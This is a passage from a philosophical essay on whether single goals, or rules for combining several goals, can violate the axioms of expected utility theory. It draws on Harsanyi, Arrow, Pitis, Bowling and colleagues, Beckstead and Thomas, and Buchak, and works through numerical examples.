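The theorem needs a different form of continuity because an agent with gaps in its preferences can violate the usual one, which requires some gamble between the best and worst of three prospects to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the utilities for two goals are (1, 1) for A, (0.2, 0.8) for B and (0, 0) for C. Every gamble between A and C has the same expected utility for both goals, so none matches B on both, and none is exactly as good as B. The theorem requires only that if one prospect stays at least as preferable as another while both gradually approach limits, the first limit is at least as preferable as the second.

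The functions in U can represent separate goals or different weightings of the same goals. Suppose the woman is sure only that knowledge counts between one and two times as much as friendship. With her earlier scores (3 and 1 for the station, 1 and 4 for her home town), the two options tie when knowledge counts 1.5 times as much. She therefore has a gap between them, because weights above 1.5 favor the station and weights below it favor her home town. If she narrows the range to between 1.6 and 2, every weight favors the station, so she prefers it and the gap disappears.

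She could also treat every conflict between her goals as a tie. Her preferences would then be complete but no longer transitive, because making the station slightly worse wouldn't break the tie. The person choosing between Austin and Boston has the same problem. So the same conflict can violate either completeness or transitivity, depending on whether she treats it as a gap or a tie.

Hara and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all of these rules. They imagine an agent as several "selves", each with its own utility function, and group the selves into coalitions. The agent finds A at least as good as B if every coalition includes at least one self that does. If each coalition has a single member, this is the rule that A must be at least as good as B by every goal. If there are three selves and every pair forms a coalition, it is majority rule. According to the theorem, any preferences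 that satisfy independence can be represented this way, provided each prospect counts as at least as good as itself. So even when these preferences are neither complete nor transitive, we can describe them as a combination of coherent rankings, though the agent needn't have formed them that way.

### Giving one goal strict priority

The woman can also avoid choosing weights by ranking outcomes by knowledge and using friendship only to break ties. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (0, 0), where the first number is the utility for knowledge and the second is the utility for friendship. She prefers A to B because it is better for knowledge, and B to C because they tie on knowledge and B is better for friendship. A gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected utility of p for knowledge. If p is greater than 0, she prefers the gamble to B, even if p is one in a billion.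 If p is 0, the gamble is C, which is worse than B. So no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, and her preferences violate continuity.

Her preferences satisfy the other three axioms. She can compare any two prospects, much as one can put any two words in alphabetical order, and her ranking is transitive. Mixing two prospects with the same third one preserves their order on each goal, so independence holds. Melvin Hausner showed in the early 1950s that without continuity, a version of expected utility theory still holds in which each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one.

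Someone who won't accept any risk of death for $10 ranks prospects in the same way, with life first and money second. The rule is coherent in most respects, but it makes the lower goal nearly irrelevant. Real options rarely tie exactly in their expected effect on knowledge, so the woman's friends would hardly ever affect her choice.

A less extreme rule is to pursue one goal as far as possible while keeping another above some minimum. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues show that this rule can violate both independence and continuity. They study when a single numerical reward can express everything an artificial agent should aim for, and one of their examples is a driverless taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Suppose the taxi maximizes its expected earnings, provided its expected safety score is at least 0.

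| | Earnings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The taxi ranks A above B because B is not safe enough. But an even gamble between B and C has an expected safety score of 0 and earns 1.5 on average, while an even gamble between A and C earns only 0.5. Both gambles meet the minimum, so the taxi ranks the one with B higher, which violates independence. The taxi also violates continuity if there is an option D that earns 3 with a safety score of 0. It ranks D above A and A above B, so continuity requires some gamble between D and B to be exactly as good as A. But any gamble with even the slightest chance of B falls below the minimum and ranks below A, and with no chance of B the gamble is just D, which ranks above A.

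### Ranking by the worst-served goal

Suppose the woman wants a balanced life, so she works out a prospect's expected utility for each goal and counts only the lowest. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), both score 0 and she is indifferent between them. A coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 for each goal, so it scores 0.5 and she prefers it to both. This violates independence, which implies that if she is indifferent between A and B, she should be equally indifferent between the coin toss and one that yields B on either side, which is the same as B.

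Fairness can be a reason to prefer a coin toss when choosing between people, but not when choosing between goals. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may toss a coin to give each child a fair chance, but nobody owes knowledge or friendship a fair chance. After the toss, the woman has a year with no friendship or no knowledge, just as she would if she had chosen A or B directly.

She could instead score each final outcome by its worst-served goal and then take the expected value. A and B still score 0, and now so does the toss. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, because she ranks prospects by the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome. But they are odd in another way, because she prefers a certain outcome of (0.5, 0.5) to the toss even though both give each of her goals the same expected utility.

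### Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

If the woman adds up weighted utilities, as she did at first, her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved something close to the converse, for a society that combines its members' preferences. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in a form that also covers one individual's competing interests. With goals in place of persons, it has four premises:

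- The ranking by each goal satisfies the four axioms.
- The agent's overall preference satisfies them as well.
- If two prospects are equally good for every goal, the agent is indifferent between them. This is Pareto indifference.
- All the rankings use the same probabilities.

It follows that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every prospect A,

V(A) = c + w₁·V₁(A) + … + wₙ·Vₙ(A),

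where V is the agent's overall expected utility and Vᵢ the expected utility for goal i. The weights are the same for all prospects.

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which says that two prospects with the same expected utility for every goal also have the same overall utility. Overall utility therefore depends only on the goals' expected utilities, V₁, …, Vₙ. If the agent mixes two prospects half and half, each goal's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two prospects, and the axioms imply that the same is true of overall utility. With other proportions, both are weighted averages in the same way. Only a weighted sum of V₁, …, Vₙ plus a constant has this property, so overall utility must take that form.

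Pitis's version allows negative weights, because Pareto indifference applies only when two prospects are equally good for every goal. To make every weight positive, we have to add that the agent prefers one prospect to another if the first is better for some goal and worse for none.

The premise about probabilities is easier to satisfy for goals than for people. People often disagree about how likely something is, and the theorem fails if their rankings rely on different beliefs. A single agent can use the same beliefs to assess a prospect against all its goals.

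Pareto indifference is more doubtful. Suppose one coin toss gives the woman either (1, 1) or (0, 0), and another gives her either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both have an expected utility of 0.5 for each goal, so Pareto indifference requires her to be indifferent between them. But she can satisfy the four axioms and still prefer the first toss because she thinks knowledge is worth little without friends to share it with, or the second because she most dreads a year with neither.

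A defender of the premise can reply that the agent has a third goal, such as having knowledge and friendship together, and that a weighted sum including this goal does fit her preferences. This is plausible in some cases. But if we can add a goal whenever a weighted sum fails to fit, the theorem no longer constrains how an agent combines its goals.

Even if we accept every premise, the theorem doesn't determine which weights the agent should use. We can infer them from an overall preference the agent already has. If the woman is indifferent between the station and her home town, then gaining 2 units of knowledge makes up for losing 3 units of friendship, so her weight for knowledge is one and a half times her weight for friendship. That ratio depends on the units in which she measures each goal.

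If she hasn't yet formed an overall preference, she could score the worst option for each goal 0 and the best 1, and weight the goals equally, but her preference between two options could then depend on what else is available. The station scores (1, 0) and her home town (0, 1), so they tie. Now add a year at sea that scores 0 for knowledge and 1 for friendship on the original scales. The home town's score for knowledge rises to 1/3, because it is no longer the worst option, and its total is now 4/3 against the station's 1. She would prefer her home town to the station only because she could also go to sea, which is worse than her home town on both goals. She can avoid this by keeping the ends of each scale fixed whatever the options are, but choosing those ends amounts to choosing the weights.

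### When the goals supply only rankings

A weighted sum requires the agent to know how much better one option is than another for each goal. If she knows only the order of the options, she faces the theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about voting. With goals in place of voters, it applies to any rule for combining rankings of three or more options that meets three conditions:

- Whatever the rankings by each goal are, the rule produces an overall ranking that is complete and transitive.
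- If one option ranks above another for every goal, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how those two rank against each other for each goal.

Arrow proved that any such rule has one goal whose strict ranking always becomes the overall ranking. In voting theory, a voter with that power is called a dictator.

Strict priority meets all three conditions, and the top-priority goal is the dictator. Majority rule has no dictator, but it can produce cycles. Giving points for each place avoids both problems but fails the third condition. Suppose an option gets 2 points for coming first on a goal, 1 for second and 0 for last. Two goals rank the options a, b, c, and a third ranks them b, c, a. Options a and b then tie with 4 points each. If c drops to last place on the third goal, a moves up to second and wins by 5 points to 4, although the order of a and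 b hasn't changed on any goal.

A rule that produces cycles for only some sets of rankings is still a problem for an agent whose goals never change, because she will face many choices during her life. If her options are varied enough, her goals are likely to rank some three of them in the pattern that produces a cycle.

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on weights, and Arrow's theorem shows that the agent can't get them from rankings alone. Arrow's result still applies when each goal has a utility function, if the overall ranking has to stay the same however we rescale each goal's utilities separately. The agent has to compare a gain on one goal with a loss on another, and she can't get that comparison from either goal.

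### Goals that discount the future differently

An agent that has settled on weights for its goals can still contradict itself over time. A discount factor is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after each period of delay. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted goals. One has a discount factor of 1, so delay makes no difference, and the other has a factor of 0.5. The agent's joint weight for each period is the average of the two goals' weights for that period.

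| | Now | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Impatient goal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Joint weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

The agent prefers 10 units of benefit now to 12.5 in the next period, because it gives the next period a weight of 0.75, and 12.5 × 0.75 is about 9.4. But it prefers 12.5 in period 3 to 10 in period 2, because the weights for those periods are 0.5625 and 0.625, and 12.5 × 0.5625 is about 7.0 while 10 × 0.625 is 6.25. The agent would always wait for the larger benefit if it had only the patient goal, and always take the smaller one if it had only the impatient goal.

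The agent's current preferences satisfy all four axioms because they come from a weighted sum. But if the agent again gives the two goals equal weight in period 2, it is in the same position as at the start and takes the 10 units it had planned to pass up.

Pitis shows how harmful this can be with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent can work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

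| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the agent puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans.

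Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that the problem extends beyond weighted sums. They consider groups whose members share the same stream of benefits but discount it at different rates, and they count several motives within one person as such a group. They require the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer and to be time consistent, which for them means, among other things, that delaying both of two streams by one period never changes which one the group prefers. Any smooth utility function for the group that meets both requirements must follow the preferences of a single member.

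With a weighted sum, the group is always biased towards the present. The impatient members' weights shrink faster with delay, so the patient members increasingly determine how the group compares distant dates. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight for a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have often used to describe individual behavior. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because under a wide class of voting rules, including majority rule, the group's preferences between streams of benefits form cycles.

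Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's time preferences. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), subjects chose streams of payments for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent. About a third chose as if they were maximizing the total. The experiment suggests that people who are trying to be fair to several interests will readily reverse their choices. It doesn't establish that ordinary procrastination has the same cause, because the subjects were not weighing their own goals.

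An agent with several goals can have time-consistent preferences by giving up time invariance. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates these two properties, which always go together for an individual with a constant discount factor. Preferences are time consistent, in this paper's sense, if a plan that is best at one date is still best at every later date. They are time invariant if they stay the same when we shift every date by the same amount. In the earlier paper *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv conclude that decision makers with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent, which is too strong if it means that they can't stick to their plans.

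The agent with discount factors of 1 and 0.5 could do this by keeping the weights it started with. In period 2 it would give the patient goal a weight of 1 and the impatient goal a weight of 0.25. Taking 10 units immediately would then be worth 10 × 1.25 = 12.5, and waiting a period for 12.5 units would be worth 12.5 × 1.125, or about 14.1, so the agent would wait, as it had planned.

Pitis reaches the same solution for artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward, designers usually make the reward depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Pitis proves that under this restriction no rule can satisfy the four axioms together with Pareto indifference and time consistency for goals with arbitrary discount factors. If the weights never change, time consistency requires every goal to have the same discount factor as the agent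 overall. Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the past, by multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every period. After one day of play, the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

This makes the agent consistent by having its preferences on the first day determine its choices on every later day. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 1/360 of what it was, although the agent may enjoy play as much as ever. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against settling long-term plans by time consistency alone, and proposes a compromise in which the agent's current weights gradually replace the old ones.

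In one version of the example, the agent slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. If nine tenths of each weight comes from the past at every step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By its first-day preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for the best one. The agent gives up a little consistency in exchange for some say over its own future, and Pitis's axioms don't specify how much it should give up.

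## Whether a single goal can violate the axioms

In each of these cases, the goals are consistent individually and violate the axioms only in combination. Whether a single goal can violate them depends on what counts as a goal. A mere want, such as the desire for friendship, doesn't rank gambles, so it can't violate an axiom. But if a goal is a ranking of prospects, it consists of many preferences, and these may be inconsistent with each other even when they all concern the same thing.

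Suppose a gambler cares only about rolling a high number and prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to roll higher. Each die below has three numbers, each on two faces.

| Die | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Die A has a 5/9 chance of beating die B, B has the same chance of beating C, and C has the same chance of beating A. As Gustafsson notes, dice like these give cyclic preferences to a gambler who prefers whichever die is more likely to win. He ranks the numbers consistently, and he has no second goal that could conflict with the first. The cycle comes from how he turns his ranking of numbers into a ranking of dice. If he ranked the dice by their average roll, he would be indifferent between all three.

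### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues examine the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal, the reward. They define a goal as a preference relation over prospects whose outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Any such relation counts as a goal, even an incoherent one, so they can ask which goals a reward can express.

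If a goal satisfies the four axioms, there is a utility function u for histories, and a designer could reward the agent at each step with the amount by which that step raises u. But this amount may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, the goal must also meet a condition on time, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Let tA be the prospect of going through step t and then facing A. For every t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

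u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)·(u(A) − u(B)).

Adding the same step before two prospects can therefore shrink the difference between them, but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r for which u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), for any step t followed by any history h.

A diner who wants variety violates the condition on time. After soup she would rather have salad, and after salad she would rather have soup, so the first meal reverses her ranking of the second. But she can still satisfy all four axioms by giving every varied pair of meals utility 1 and every repeated pair utility 0, so wanting variety is not irrational. The condition limits what a reward without memory can express, and a designer can avoid that limit by letting the reward depend on the previous meal as well. The driverless taxi with a minimum for safety is different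 because its ranking violates independence and continuity, and adding memory to the reward would not change that.

Bowling and colleagues don't think people's well-known violations of the axioms count against their account, because having a goal is different from acting in pursuit of it. That is a good answer if people choose badly by their own standards, but it doesn't cover someone like the gambler, whose choices match his ranking perfectly.

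### Contradictory and impossible goals

A self-contradictory goal seems the easiest kind to call irrational. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) imagines an artificial agent whose final goal both requires and prohibits paperclips less than 20 nanometres long. He calls this goal incoherent, but by coherence he means a good overall fit between an agent's goals, plans and beliefs, which is broader than satisfying the four axioms.

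We can apply the axioms only once we know how the agent ranks outcomes. If only complete success counts, no outcome succeeds, because no world both contains tiny paperclips and lacks them. All outcomes then tie, and an agent that is indifferent between them satisfies all four axioms. Outcomes also tie if the agent both gains and loses a point for each tiny paperclip. If the agent instead strictly prefers a world with tiny paperclips to one without, and also the reverse, no ranking fits, because strict preference can't run in both directions. The contradictory goal therefore doesn't violate an axiom, because it either ranks all outcomes equally or doesn't define a ranking.

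Petersen's other example is a goal of making paperclips from phlebotinum, an imaginary substance. The axioms allow this goal even if the agent believes there is no phlebotinum, though Petersen holds that coherence prohibits it in that case. Such an agent gives every available option zero chance of success, so the goal never affects its choices. The agent can still rank a world with phlebotinum paperclips above all others, much as a widow can wish her husband were alive again. Neither the agent nor the widow believes anything false, so this isn't one of Hume's cases of a passion based on a false belief.

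Bowling and colleagues discuss a less obvious kind of goal that no outcome can satisfy. Suppose a designer cares which button a machine would press in a room it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same histories, so a ranking of histories can't favor either. The designer's wish breaks no axiom, but it doesn't count as a preference between outcomes.

### Goals without an upper limit

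Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible, and ranks prospects by the expected number saved, seems to have a consistent goal. She finds saving ten lives for certain exactly as good as a half chance of saving twenty. If every prospect has finitely many possible outcomes, every expected number is finite, and her preferences satisfy all four axioms. This is true even if there is no limit on how many lives she could save, because each prospect still has a largest possible outcome.

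The gamble G, a version of the St Petersburg gamble, has a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and in general a 1/2ⁿ chance of saving 2ⁿ. Each outcome adds one life to the expected number, so the sum grows without limit. If we replace every outcome after the nth with saving nobody, the gamble is worth n lives. G is better than each of these shortened gambles, and therefore better than any finite number of lives. But G can only save a finite number, so the life-saver prefers G to every one of its possible outcomes.

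Continuity then fails. It requires some probability p at which a gamble that yields G with probability p, and otherwise saves nobody, is exactly as good as saving one life. If p is greater than 0, the gamble is better than saving any finite number of lives, and if p is 0, it saves nobody, which is worse than saving one life.

Giving G infinite utility doesn't help. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a woman called Lin who values money as the life-saver values lives. Suppose she values something, perhaps true love, more than any finite sum. Then she also values it more than a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, because the ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum. No outcome is worth exactly as much to her as the ticket, so no utility that an outcome could have is the right one for the ticket.

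Lin's preferences also cost her money. She holds ticket A for one such gamble, and a stranger offers to trade her ticket B and $100 for it. Ticket B is for a separate but identical gamble. The trip to make the trade costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. She still values A above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had won.

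With foresight, Lin would stay at home, but foresight doesn't protect her in another version. There, the stranger will visit her, tell her what A has won and let her pay $100 to swap it for B, unless she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She foresees that she would swap whatever A had won, and she would now rather keep A and lose $50 than have B and lose $100. So she pays the $50, although she could have kept A for nothing by letting the stranger come and refusing the swap.

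Russell and Isaacs trace these losses to a principle they call Countable Independence. Under this principle, if each prospect in an infinite list is at least as good as its counterpart in a second list, then a mixture of the first list is at least as good as a mixture of the second in the same proportions. The first mixture is better if any prospect with some chance of occurring is better than its counterpart. G is a mixture of its own outcomes, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of G. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so the principle implies that G is better than itself.

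Paul Christiano's *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* gives a proof with weaker assumptions. The proof doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that the agent has a utility function. In terms of lives, suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving 1 person, a 1/8 chance of saving 3 and a 1/16 chance of saving 9, with each further prize three times as large and half as likely. If we replace each outcome with a coin toss between saving nobody and the next larger prize, the life-saver prefers every replacement, since a half chance of saving 3 people, for example, is better than saving 1. But the chance of saving 1 person is now half of 1/2, the chance of saving 3 is half of 1/4, and so on, so all the probabilities are the same as before. She has improved every outcome and ended up with the same gamble. The pizza customer with a free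 ticket had the same problem, but his depended on a cycle among three slices, while the life-saver ranks her outcomes consistently.

If there is also no limit on how bad outcomes can be, the result is worse. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of saving 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. These outcomes contribute +1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16 and so on to the expected number of lives saved. If we add these terms in pairs, starting with the first two, every pair is negative, which suggests that the gamble is worse than doing nothing. If we leave the first term on its own and pair the rest in order, the first term and every pair are positive, which suggests that it is better.

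The life-saver could avoid this by refusing to rank prospects with infinitely many outcomes. A commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a milder restriction, which allows such prospects only if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough for the sums to converge. Christiano answered that his beliefs about how many happy people the world might contain don't seem to meet this condition. If rationality doesn't depend on luck, as Gustafsson holds, the life-saver also can't defend herself by pointing out that nobody will ever offer her G.

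Countable Independence goes beyond the four axioms. Gustafsson notes that he would need an extra principle of this kind to extend expected utility theory to prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for ordinary independence support the stronger principle just as well, since both protect agents from choosing dominated strategies when they learn something new. Replying that rationality concerns only what an agent does at a single moment would undermine the argument for ordinary independence too. Still, Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that the principle is true. Methuselah would count as irrational if, for any chance above zero, there were some number of extra years for which he would take that chance over a certain dollar, and they see nothing obviously wrong with such preferences.

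### The price of a limit

The life-saver can still think that more lives are always better. She could give saving n lives the utility n/(n + 1 billion), which rises with every life but never reaches 1. Every gamble then has a finite expected utility, and she satisfies Countable Independence. But she can no longer rank gambles by the expected number of lives saved.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how bad the consequences of this can be. In its opening story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

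Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory of how to value small chances of very large goods must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that each option is unattractive. If the theory is reckless, any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. If it is timid, sometimes no increase in the size of a prize makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. If it is non-transitive, each trade in a series can be an improvement even though the last prospect is no better than the first.

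The life-saver whose utility has an upper limit is timid. Saving 99 billion lives has utility 0.99 for her, so she prefers saving them for certain to a 98 percent chance of saving any larger number.

Her choices can also depend on lives that she can't affect. Suppose her utility function covers all the lives that anyone has ever saved, and she is 99.9 percent sure that people in a distant galaxy saved 99 billion long ago. Otherwise, they saved none. She must choose between saving a million people if the story is true and saving 200,000 if it is false. If it is true, a million more lives add only about 0.0000001 to her utility. If it is false, 200,000 lives add about 0.0002, or about 0.0000002 after she multiplies by the 0.1 percent chance. The limit on her utility, which is supposed to stop long shots from dominating her choices, therefore makes her prefer a 0.1 percent chance of saving 200,000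 people to a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the citizens of a utopia neglect one another because of a small doubt about their history books.

Recklessness has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent will prefer some gambles to every one of their own outcomes, provided its preferences are transitive and it never ranks a prospect below one that is sure to turn out no better. This holds whether or not the agent maximizes expected utility. Under the same assumptions, it will also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good for certain.

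These consequences would make either a limited or an unlimited concern for lives hard for many people to accept, but they don't show that either is inconsistent. Countable Independence raises a different kind of objection, because it rules out the unlimited ranking whatever else the life-saver cares about. If rationality requires Countable Independence, then a single goal, understood as a ranking of prospects, can be irrational. But it would still be acceptable to prefer more lives to fewer, however large the numbers.

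### Caution about risk

Caution can also lead a person with a single, limited goal to violate independence. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak describes a man named Maurice who faces a version of Allais's choices with larger prizes.

| | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| M2 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| M3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| M4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

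Maurice prefers M1 to M2 and M4 to M3, for the same reasons as people who face the smaller prizes. Again, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

Buchak distinguishes two reasons for avoiding risk. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so she prefers $50 to a coin toss for $100. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers the certain $50 because he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by supposing that extra money is worth less and less to them, which gets Bob's reason wrong. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation can also get other preferences wrong. If it is right, someone who would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she was must also refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large, though hardly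 anyone is that cautious.

In Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. Suppose a gamble yields the better of two outcomes with probability p. Its value is

u(worse) + r(p)·(u(better) − u(worse)).

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each further gain in utility, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much. As Richard Pettigrew explains in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), the total is ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p. If r(p) = p², the agent gives improbable gains less weight. Suppose Maurice's utilities for $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

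| | Expected utility | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| M2 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| M3 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| M4 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

In M3, for instance, Maurice has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.1 chance of $5 million, so its risk-weighted value is 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. That is lower than M4's, although M3 has the higher expected utility. M1 still has a higher risk-weighted value than M2, so both of his preferences fit the theory.

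Buchak considers Maurice's caution a permissible way to pursue his goal, not part of the goal itself. She argues that an agent who knows how much they value each outcome and how likely each is must still decide when to give up a good chance of something decent for a small chance of something better. Two people may want money equally and agree about all the probabilities, yet decide differently. Expected utility theory requires both to choose whatever is best on average.

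Defenders of that answer aren't persuaded by how common Maurice's preferences are. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that a mismatch between the theory and people's actual choices may have no bearing on what is rational. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew argues that if an agent departs from expected utility, her preferences won't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. This is a serious objection only if expected utility is the right way to estimate an option's worth, which Buchak denies.

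A stronger objection is that this kind of caution can lead someone to prefer ignorance. Russell and Isaacs point out that someone who violates independence may pay to avoid learning something before she chooses, and that Buchak herself calls this "somewhat unpalatable". But this objection, like the money pump against Allais's preferences, assumes decision-tree separability, so a defender of resolute choice can reject it.

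Other kinds of caution are harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that values a high average reward but subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the possible totals spread around their average. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. With a large enough penalty, it chooses the opposite of what it got at first, so that its total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the condition on time, and making the reward depend on the first result does solve it in this example. But the agent's ranking also violates independence. If it subtracts three times the variance, it prefers 1 to 0 but would rather have 0 for certain than an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. It turns down a chance to gain with no risk of loss. Buchak's theory never recommends this, because r always rises with p.

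Even great caution wouldn't stop the life-saver from being reckless either. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a chance p of saving y lives has a risk-weighted value of r(p)·u(y), and if u has no limit, then for any p above zero, some y is large enough to make up for the low probability. She would also need a limit on how much she valued saving any number of lives.

If Maurice's goal is to have money, it doesn't include his caution, and we can criticize the caution without criticizing the goal. If his goal is a ranking of gambles, it includes the caution and violates independence by itself. He might also say that he hates leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million. Then he cares about something besides money, and the table doesn't fully describe the outcomes.

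### How finely to count goals

If we count each preference for one option over another as a separate goal, no single goal can violate an axiom, as moderate Humeans claim. Transitivity and independence each relate several comparisons, continuity relates two comparisons to a range of gambles, and an agent violates completeness only by lacking a preference.

We can also count several goals as one. Suppose the woman who wants knowledge, friendship and adventure says that she has only one terminal goal, a good life, and that these are its parts. If she prefers whichever option is better on most of these parts, her preferences under that single goal are cyclic. Strict priority and mixed discount rates can also occur within what a person calls one goal.

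The life-saver's goal can be split into one goal for each person she might save. Each of these goals has utility 1 if that person lives and 0 otherwise, so each is bounded and raises no difficulty about infinite gambles. The difficulty arises because she adds them up with equal weights and there is no limit on how many people she might save.

Maurice's goal can be split into two goals, getting at least $1 million and getting $5 million. If he ranked gambles by his chance of achieving either goal alone, he would satisfy all four axioms. He violates independence because he squares the two chances before adding them. If we describe him as having two goals, the violation comes from his rule for combining them, though his preferences are the same under either description.

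## Whether any one goal is to blame for an inconsistent set

No single preference in the pizza customer's cycle (onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, mushroom over onion) stands out as the mistake, and it can be just as hard to blame a single goal. The woman who follows the majority of her goals prefers the research station to her home town, her home town to the sea, and the sea to the station. Each of her three goals supports two of these preferences. Suppose she stops caring about adventure and treats a split between knowledge and friendship as a tie. Both remaining goals favor her home town over the sea, but they disagree about how the station compares with either. She therefore prefers her home town to the sea but is indifferent between the station and each of them, which still violates transitivity. The same happens if she drops either of the other goals instead. Under majority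 rule, she would have to give up two goals to become coherent, but she could keep all three if she added up weighted utilities instead. Her combination rule is therefore a better candidate for blame than any of her goals.

As far as we know, the customer has no combination rule to change. A critic must either blame one of his preferences or fault only their combination.

### Wide and narrow scope

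There are two ways to state transitivity as a requirement of rationality:

- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if you prefer a to b and b to c, you prefer a to c).
- Narrow scope: if you prefer a to b and b to c, rationality requires that (you prefer a to c).

The wide-scope version forbids having the first two preferences without the third. You can comply by acquiring the third or by giving up either of the others. Under the narrow-scope version, once you have the first two preferences, you can comply only by acquiring the third.

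On the wide-scope reading, the customer must change at least one of his preferences, but it doesn't matter which. The narrow-scope reading, which seems more likely to single out one preference as the mistake, makes three demands of him. Because he prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, he must prefer onion to mushroom. By the same reasoning, he must prefer pineapple to onion, and mushroom to pineapple. Each pair of his preferences therefore requires him to reverse the third, so no single one is to blame. If he met all three demands at once, he would have a new cycle in the opposite direction, and he would have to reverse that one too.

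The main argument for wide scope comes from cases in which one of the attitudes is already bad. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* describes a man who wants to poison a wealthy aunt, and the best means is cyanide. If wanting to poison her were enough to make it true that he ought to use the best means, then he ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements*, avoids this conclusion by widening the scope of "ought", so that the man ought to (give her cyanide if he wants to kill her). He can satisfy this requirement by no longer wanting to kill her.

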